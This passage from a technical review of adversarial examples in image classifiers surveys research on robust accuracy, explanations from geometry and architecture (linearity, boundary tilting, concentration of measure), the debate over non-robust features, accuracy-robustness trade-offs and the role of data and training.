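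The limit might also come from the test. A perturbation budget should be too small to change an image's correct label, but on CIFAR-10's tiny images, perturbations within the budget sometimes do change it. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified and showed them to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of these four evaluators could recognise the original class. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

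If people classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. However, three team members are too few to establish a human benchmark, and the attack targeted the network's weaknesses rather than human ones. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% instead of 73.7%.

### Whether robust networks see as people do

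*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adversarial training makes networks classify images as people do, as shared mistakes like these might suggest. The study used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, including the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L in the table.

They used an image generator to create pictures that two of the networks confidently assigned to different classes. For example, one network might classify a picture as a lion and the other as a container ship. They adjusted the generator's inputs with a gradient-free search until each network gave a high probability to its assigned class. This produced 1,008 images covering all six pairs of networks. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each image.

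Each network agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance level, on images designed to make it disagree with another network. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks did no better on images where all ten people agreed.

The four networks' average agreement with people's choices had to be 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and every human choice matched exactly one of them. But an individual network could have scored much higher. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network agreed with them about 86% of the time, but none of the networks came close to that with people's actual choices.

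Images designed to make other networks disagree give a fairer measure of how often a network ordinarily agrees with people. The four networks matched people's choices on these images 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust networks that had not been used to create the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

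These results are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains a network's predictions only within a small distance of its training images, and the generated pictures could lie well outside that range.

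## Explanations of adversarial examples from geometry and architecture

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but it does not explain why ordinary training leaves them so fragile. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets spread through image space as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A random test image would almost never fall into a pocket, yet every image would have one nearby. They did not explain why training should create such pockets. Later researchers have looked for a reason in the number of pixels, the shape of the boundary between classes, and the architecture.

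### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. With a budget of ε per value, the fast gradient sign method is exact for such a classifier and moves the score by

ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. If m is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the score moves by 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and by 47 for an ImageNet image with 150,528. Random noise that changes each value by the same amount has far less effect, because most of its contributions cancel. With weights of similar size, it moves the score by about εm√n, or 0.017 on CIFAR-10.

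Linear classifiers are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations. With a perturbation of size ε = 0.25, the error of a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this vulnerability because their designers choose nearly linear components, such as ReLU, to make training easier. When they moved an image along the attack direction, the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space.

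The linear account also explains why one perturbation can fool several networks. A perturbation works if it points roughly along the gradient, and networks that learn similar weights have similar gradients. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time.

However, deep networks are not as linear as the argument assumes. A ReLU network is linear only within each of many small regions of image space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. The network is therefore not exactly linear between the two images, but its slope may change little from one region to the next. The success of one-step attacks suggests that the slope at the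 original image is still useful for finding adversarial examples. PGD recomputes the slope and is more successful, which shows that the original slope is an imperfect guide.

### Does the number of pixels matter?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument accounts for how adding pixels increases the change in the score, but not for how it also increases the score that the attacker has to overcome. If both grow in proportion to n, the attack gets no easier.

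They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives almost the same typical change per pixel at both sizes, 0.16 and 0.155.

Both sides can be right, because the answer depends on how the score grows with the number of input values, n. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that small perturbations suffice to fool a linear classifier when |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. For an ℓ∞ budget, the smallest change per pixel that reaches the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖₁. In an enlarged digit, neighbouring pixels are near copies that push the score the same way, so |w·x| and ‖w‖₁ grow together and the required change per pixel stays roughly constant. If the contributions instead had random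 signs, the score would grow only as √n, and the required change would shrink as 1/√n. It would then be seven times smaller for ImageNet's 150,528 values than for CIFAR-10's 3,072.

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker can change its output only by turning the right half grey and then the opposite colour. A person would see this as a change of class.

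### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose the class depends on the sign of a quantity a, which is always +1 or −1, while a second quantity b stays within a few thousandths of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of a and one that uses the sign of a + 100b agree on all real data, because 100b is never more than a few tenths. But the second classifier's boundary is tilted so far that it runs almost parallel to the direction in which the data vary most. An attacker can therefore fool it by changing b by about 0.01, whereas fooling the first classifier requires changing a by 1.

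The boundary's tilt gives a reason why ordinary testing misses adversarial examples, whereas saying that the boundary lies close to the images only restates that such examples exist. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the data have variance 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data, but brings a typical image about six times closer to the boundary.

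Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. When they trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, with strong regularisation, its weight vector pointed within about 4° of the line between the average images of a 3 and a 7. The perturbations that fooled it were visible and resembled the difference between the two digits. With weak regularisation, the angle was 83°, and the perturbations became faint and noise-like, as they are for deep networks. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. They therefore suggested that deep networks suffer from a nonlinear form of the same tilting.

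Their own results show that overfitting cannot be the only cause. When they rescaled each pixel before training and chose the regularisation that performed best, test error fell slightly to 1.2%, but the angle was about 86°. Rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, so even a well-regularised classifier relied on them. Overfitting also does not easily explain Szegedy and colleagues' finding that perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. If each network's boundary tilted to fit accidents of its own training images, the tilts should have little in common.

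### When errors must lie near everything

Other researchers asked whether the data could make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Like Nagarajan and Kolter, they used the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres, here with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions.

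Nearly all points on a high-dimensional sphere lie close to the equator, whichever point one picks as the pole. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. It happens because the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 when n is 500.

Now suppose a classifier misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere. To keep these errors as far as possible from the other points, one would gather them into a cap around a pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the sphere reaches down to a height of only 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10. The average distance to the nearest error is then about 0.10, and no other arrangement does better. In general, the limit is approximately

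average distance to the nearest error ≤ z/√n,

where a standard normal variable exceeds z with a probability equal to the error rate. Raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.23 requires an error rate of one in ten million.

Trained networks came close to this limit. One made no errors on 20 million random points, yet an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

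The theorem allows a network to avoid adversarial examples by making no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, it learned the wrong length for most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes. These inaccuracies averaged out on random points, and the network again made no errors in 20 million tries, but an attacker could exploit them.

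Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, closed this escape for some distributions. They considered images as points in a cube, with each of the n values between 0 and 1, and any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

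1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest density of the class, where a class spread evenly over the cube has density 1. Shafahi and colleagues print 2π in the exponent, but the inequality they derive it from gives π. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A distance of 1 is tiny compared with the cube's diagonal, which is √n, or about 55 for CIFAR-10. The result holds even for a classifier that labels every original image correctly.

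In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi proved a similar result for images that a smooth generator produces from normally distributed random numbers.

### Whether photographs meet the assumptions

Shafahi and colleagues' bound depends heavily on U. If each of the 3,072 values in one class of CIFAR-10 images used only half of its available range, the class would occupy 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U would be at least about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then give no guarantee for ε below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of random noise. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the data distribution, rather than dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

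Real classes seem to be confined to small regions of image space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changed their dimension but not their subject. As resolution rose, the share of image space that each class occupied fell exponentially. Pal and colleagues had earlier shown that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is confined in this way. Confinement does not guarantee robustness, but it contradicts the assumption behind the inevitability theorems.

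Attacks nevertheless became easier at higher resolution, for ordinary networks and for those designed to be robust. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect, but they used a linear classifier and different data. They enlarged digits by interpolation, which adds no information, whereas a sharper photograph contains fine detail that a network may come to rely on. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the data or the architecture of deep networks.

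Gilmer and colleagues tested their own explanation on MNIST and found that it did not fully account for how close errors are to the digits. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. A real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about a fifth of the distance that the geometry of the digits would allow.

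A network near the limit on the spheres can become more robust only by making fewer errors. Adversarial training usually makes networks trained on photographs more robust while they make more errors on unaltered images, which also implies that ordinary networks cannot be at such a limit.

Human vision is further evidence, since a theorem about every possible classifier would cover it too. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, so a classifier that handles those perturbations much better does exist. This does not prove that people have no adversarial examples, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system to search for them. Tanay and Griffin challenged anyone worried about human adversarial examples to generate them.

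Zhao reads the concentration theorems as a warning about geometry but doubts that they alone explain adversarial examples in practice. He also suggests that a robust classifier may exist, and the data may contain enough information to identify it, but a restricted class of training algorithms may be unable to find it efficiently.

### Fragility before training

The architecture might make adversarial examples inevitable even if the data do not. One way to isolate its effect is to study networks with random weights, which have learned nothing from data. Daniely and Shacham proved in 2020 that fully connected random networks in which each layer is narrower than the one before have adversarial examples at a relative distance of about 1/√d, where d is the number of input values. Bartlett and colleagues later relaxed the condition on width, and Montanari and Wu removed it in 2023.

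*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the existence result to convolutional networks. The argument is simplest for activation functions with ρ(−z) = −ρ(z). Random filters have no preferred direction among the input channels, so rotating the channel values of an image has the same effect as drawing new filters. Half of all rotations give a positive output and half a negative one, so by concentration of measure almost every rotation lies close to one that gives the opposite sign. The concentration comes from the random weights, so the proof needs no assumption about how images are distributed.

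Daniely's proof gives no method for finding the perturbation, and its bound on the perturbation's size shrinks as the number of channels grows, rather than the number of pixels. A colour photograph has only three channels, so the bound is too large to be useful.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved on both points. They consider a random convolutional network that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. For any fixed image whose values have size at most 1, a single gradient step flips the sign with probability at least 95%. The step's length does not grow with the number of input values, d. If most of these values are well away from zero, the image's ℓ2 norm grows as √d, so the step's size relative to the image shrinks as 1/√d. For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, this ratio is 0.26% times an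 unspecified constant that depends on the architecture.

The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

1. **The output is small.** |H(x)| ≤ a for some constant a.
2. **The gradient is large.** ‖∇H(x)‖ ≥ C for some constant C.
3. **The gradient is nearly constant nearby.** Within distance 2a/C of x, it changes by at most C/3.

Suppose a = 3, C = 2 and the output is positive. The gradient has length at least 2 at the image, and at least 2 − 2/3 = 4/3 anywhere within distance 3. Moving downhill for a distance of 3 lowers the output by at least 4. Since the output was at most 3, it becomes negative. Daniely and Mehalel need a more technical version of the argument to show that one straight step is enough.

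These lemmas fill the gaps in the linear argument. The third lemma proves that the network is almost linear over the relevant distance. The first answers Tanay and Griffin's objection. Random weights are unrelated to the image, so their contributions to the score mostly cancel, and the score does not grow along with the attacker's influence.

Training may undo either property. A trained network's weights are closely related to its images, and a good classifier gives those images large scores. An untrained network has not learned the correct answers, so a flipped sign shows that it is sensitive but not that it has made an error. Daniely cites proofs by Vardi and colleagues and by Melamed and colleagues that some trained networks also have adversarial examples, but these proofs cover only two-layer networks.

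The theorem does not cover the usual network designs, even with random weights. It treats depth as a constant and requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to extend to it. The number of channels must not grow much from layer to layer, and every layer, including the input, must have at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of pixel positions in channels. Standard networks start with three channels and widen sharply. The 0.26% figure therefore illustrates how the effect scales with image size, but it has not been proven for any ImageNet classifier.

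### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues studied the size of the set of images that a trained network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". They called this set the class's perceptual manifold. To sample it, they started from an image of uniform random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise the probability of "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times per class and estimated the dimension of the resulting set in two ways.

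The participation ratio is the effective rank R₀ from the theory of benign overfitting, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are here the variances of the samples along their principal directions. Variances of 1, 1 and 0.01 give 2.02, because the third direction contributes very little. The other method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In 20 dimensions, the second neighbour is typically 3.5% further away than the first, and in 500 dimensions only 0.14%. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has a very large number of samples, so its results for networks are lower bounds. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, where the maximum possible dimension is 3,072.

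| Images of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images a standard network assigns to it | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Images the most robust networks assign to it | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues' headline comparison of 3,060 dimensions against 20 mixes results from two methods. Comparing results from the same method gives 3,060 against 10, or at least 500 against 20. The gap is huge either way. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 for a standard ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images.

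They propose that this gap causes adversarial examples. If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, any picture of a dog should be close to it. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid of dimension d in a space of dimension D. The directions that the ellipsoid lacks contribute (D − d)/6 to its expected squared distance from a random point. With D = 3,072, that is about 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The rest of the distance depends on the ellipsoid's size, so even a ball with all 3,072 dimensions can be far from almost every point if it is tiny.

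Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and further from random noise. Salvatore and colleagues plot this trend but give no correlation coefficient. For the most robust networks, samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

Part of this correlation may follow from the sampling method. Every search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples are almost pure noise. The participation ratio of a million images of pure noise would be about 3,063, almost the same as for the standard network. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave more of a common pattern in the samples and lower their dimension. To that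 extent, the dimension measures the network's sensitivity to small changes, which is what it is supposed to explain.

An experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, strengthens this suspicion. The set of images that CLIP matched with a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the set it matched with "a photo of a bedroom", so the number of dimensions is weak evidence of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms.

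The results are still new in showing that adversarial training also changes how a network responds to noise far from its training images. Salvatore and colleagues found that this response is related to how the network responds to photographs. If a network's set for the class "truck" was far from noise, it was also far from natural images. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen the same overconfidence in 2014, when a standard MNIST network assigned 98.35% of pure noise images to some digit with a probability above one half.

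The claim that robustness requires a low dimension is harder to support. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43%, although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. None of these networks was designed to lower the dimension, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of dimension from the other effects of adversarial training. A more direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional sets, without showing it any adversarial examples, and then attack it.

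## Explanations of adversarial examples from data and training

### Patterns that predict but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attackers exploit patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. By contrast, accounts based on geometry and architecture mostly treat adversarial examples as a flaw in the classifier.

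They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

Suppose ear shape and a faint fur texture both help to tell cats from dogs, each with a usefulness of 0.5. An attacker can change the ear feature by at most 0.1 and the texture feature by up to 2. In the worst case, the usefulness of the ear feature falls to 0.4, while that of the texture feature falls to −1.5, so the texture points to the wrong class. The texture is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. Ordinary training uses both features, because any feature that predicts the label can help reduce the loss.

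### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network give that answer. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat may now carry the label "dog".
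4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone, then test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

In one version they drew the target classes at random, so a few targets matched the true class. In the other, the target was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's categories into nine broad classes. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered test images.

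| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-target result is more striking because a network that learned from visible features would label real cats as deer and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered photographs.

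This would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks on the original network.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network produced similar representations of the two. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% clean accuracy and 21.9% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On the original images, ordinary training gave 0% robust accuracy and adversarial training gave 70.9%. Changing the data therefore improved robustness, but robust accuracy was less than a third of what adversarial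 training achieved.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that random targets start with no connection to visible features such as ear shape, so an attack that makes a cat's ears slightly more dog-like creates a weak but consistent one. A linear classifier trained on the random-target data using only provably robust features scored 23.5% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. With fixed targets it scored 6.8%, so this kind of leakage does not explain the fixed-target result, which is the more striking one. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%.

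Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the experiment works even without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 images it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the network that produced them. The reply accepts this but identifies the information as features. If the first network labels a horse on grass as a frog, the second can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true.

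Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. His attack pushes one network towards the target class while keeping ten similar networks on the correct answer. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time. It fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time. A network trained on Nakkiran's examples with fixed targets classified only 2.5% of real images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD examples.

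*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that the original paper never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. It argues that attackers could still exploit those features even if the other causes, or "bugs", were removed. Nakkiran's result supports the original paper's account of transfer, because a new network trained on the examples that did not transfer learned nothing useful.

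### How often attacks use shared features

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the CIFAR-10 experiment with similar results, 62.0% for random targets and 33.4% for fixed ones. They then estimated how often PGD produces each type of adversarial example. For every successful attack, they measured how much it changed the average output of four other networks with the same architecture, and divided this by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A ratio near zero suggests a bug specific to the attacked network.

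| Budget | Ordinary network: ratio below 0.1 | Adversarially trained network: ratio below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on the ordinary network also affected the other networks. Adversarial training raised the average ℓ∞ change needed to manipulate shared features from 0.013 to 0.051. However, networks with the same architecture could share a flaw unrelated to the data, and this measure would count it as a feature.

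Crawford and colleagues also retested the images meant to contain only robust features. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a network trained on them in the ordinary way had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Most successful attacks at this budget still used shared features, so altering the images had not removed the non-robust features.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful. Li and colleagues trained networks without labels on images altered to contain either robust or non-robust features, then added a linear classifier. With contrastive learning, which teaches a network to match modified copies of the same picture, robust features gave 79.1% of the accuracy that natural CIFAR-10 images gave, and non-robust features gave 43.3%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features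 shortcuts that suit one method of training. This result limits the value of non-robust features as general descriptions of an image, but it does not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, who define usefulness as predicting the label.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict

If non-robust features help with classification, not using them may reduce accuracy. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed an example in which the label y is +1 or −1. One strong input equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak inputs is a random number with mean ηy and variance 1.

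With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak inputs has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can change every input by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak input from 0.03y to −0.03y, which reduces accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

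Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. To exceed 95% ordinary accuracy, a classifier must follow the weak inputs when they contradict the strong one. The attack makes the weak inputs wrong, and in most cases they then contradict the strong one.

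Ilyas and colleagues calculated how adversarial training changes a classifier in a related model, where each class follows a normal distribution. With independent inputs, the best ordinary classifier gives each one a weight of μ/σ², its mean divided by its variance. Adversarial training keeps the mean but replaces the variance with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. Suppose a faint input has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, while a strong one has mean 1 and variance 1. Ordinary training gives them weights of 10 and 1. If 1/λ = 0.1, adversarial training gives them 0.73 and 0.84, so the faint input no longer dominates.

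In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued that real images do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They found that even the closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differed by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. A classifier that assigns each point to the nearest class would therefore be both accurate and robust on these images.

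Large distances between sampled images do not show that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. In Tsipras and colleagues' distribution with 10,000 weak inputs, virtually every pair of examples differs by more than 4 in at least one input, far more than the perturbation budget of 0.06, yet the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. The nearest-class classifier works on the sample but may fail on new images.

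People easily recognise perturbed photographs, and Wu and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by using synthetic images in adversarial training. These findings are stronger evidence against a fixed trade-off between the two. At least part of the usual loss of accuracy therefore comes from having too little data.

### Too little data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues studied a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed to learn a robust one grows roughly as √d, where d is the dimension of the data.

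Suppose each example has a label y and 10,000 inputs, where input i is yθᵢ plus random noise with standard deviation 5, and each θᵢ is +1 or −1. A simple learner multiplies each example by its label, averages the results and uses the average as its weights.

- **One example.** On a new input, the correct class typically wins by a score of 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is nearly always right. But the weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 4. An attack with ε = 0.5 moves the score by 0.5 × 4 × 10,000 = 20,000 and makes nearly every answer wrong.
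- **One hundred examples.** Averaging reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5, and their average size falls to about 1. The same attack moves the score by only 5,000, so the classifier is nearly always right even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning method can succeed with fewer examples in this model. The model assumes normally distributed noise and a known, simple class structure. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on simple Gaussian data, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on clean test data even when training perturbations are so strong that almost every example is effectively mislabelled. This does not happen on CIFAR-10, which is a reason for caution in generalising from Gaussian models.

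The main prediction still fits the evidence from photographs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) notes that adversarially trained networks resisted almost all attacks on their training images but fewer than 60% on test images. It also proves that unlabelled examples can supply much of the missing information, since they show how the inputs vary.

A shortage of data explains less well why adversarial examples transfer between networks. In the example above, two classifiers trained on different single examples have mostly unrelated noise in their weights, so an attack on one would move the other's score by only about 800 out of 10,000. Szegedy and colleagues found much more transfer than this between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

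### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

The data may contain enough information to identify a robust classifier that no practical algorithm can find. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task in which a modest number of examples determines a robust classifier, and an efficient algorithm can learn an accurate but fragile one. However, learning a robust one takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages, roughly as gradient descent on large batches does.

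Their proof covers a specially designed pair of distributions. Ilyas and colleagues point out that related constructions deliberately add a non-robust feature to each input, a faint signal that reveals the label. Nobody has shown that the problem is as hard for photographs, and the partial success of adversarial training suggests that it is easier.

### Robust classifiers that gradient training misses

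Even when a robust network is easy to write down, gradient descent may prefer a fragile one. Suppose there are m = 100 training examples in d = 10,000 dimensions, each of length √d = 100 and all at right angles to one another. A linear classifier can fit them with the weights

w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m) / d.

The linear classifier gives every example a score of +1 or −1, matching its label. Its weight vector has length √(m/d) = 0.1, so an ℓ2 change of 1/0.1 = 10 is enough to bring any example to the boundary. A two-layer network could give each example xᵢ its own neuron, which fires only when x · xᵢ exceeds d/2. An attacker would then have to move an example by 50 to switch off its neuron or switch on another.

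Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that training leads two-layer ReLU networks to a solution resembling the average. With input dimension d and m training examples, perturbations of order √(d/m) fool the trained network, although there are networks that resist perturbations of order √d. The proof assumes that the training examples are nearly perpendicular, that the network fits them all, and that training continues until the loss approaches zero.

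Frei and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* for data grouped into k clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. The implicit bias of training leads to a network that generalises well to new points but is also vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k).

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, got gradient training to find a robust network on clustered data by replacing ReLU with a version that raises each neuron's response to a power. A neuron pointing to the average of 100 perpendicular clusters has an alignment of only 0.1 with each, and cubing reduces this to 0.001. The change therefore favours neurons that specialise in one cluster. Binghui Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, obtained robustness by giving the network a separate label for each cluster, so that it had to tell the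 clusters apart.

These results show that gradient descent does not always produce fragile networks. But they concern shallow networks and nearly perpendicular data, whereas photographs overlap heavily because they share brightness, colours and smooth regions.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) prove in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* that, for some tasks, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable once there are enough examples, even though a stable and accurate network of another size exists. Adversarial training cannot help, because the theorem covers every setting of the weights. More data can make the problem worse, because the number of examples grows while the network's size stays the same.

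The theorem requires very large datasets relative to the network. With hidden layers of N₁, N₂, … neurons, the number of training and validation examples must be at least a constant times

[(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) …]^(3/2).

For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, like the one in the random-label experiment, that is about 1.6 trillion times an unspecified constant. The theorem also guarantees stability only against perturbations up to a size that shrinks as 1/n⁴, where n is the number of examples in the larger of the two sets. For n = 50,000, this is about 10⁻¹⁹, ignoring constants, while one step in a pixel's colour value is about 0.004. The theorem proves that there can be stable networks that a fixed architecture cannot produce, but it does not explain why ordinary image classifiers fail under perturbations of 8/255.

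### Storing more features than dimensions

In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so if it stores a third feature, some of the features' directions will overlap.

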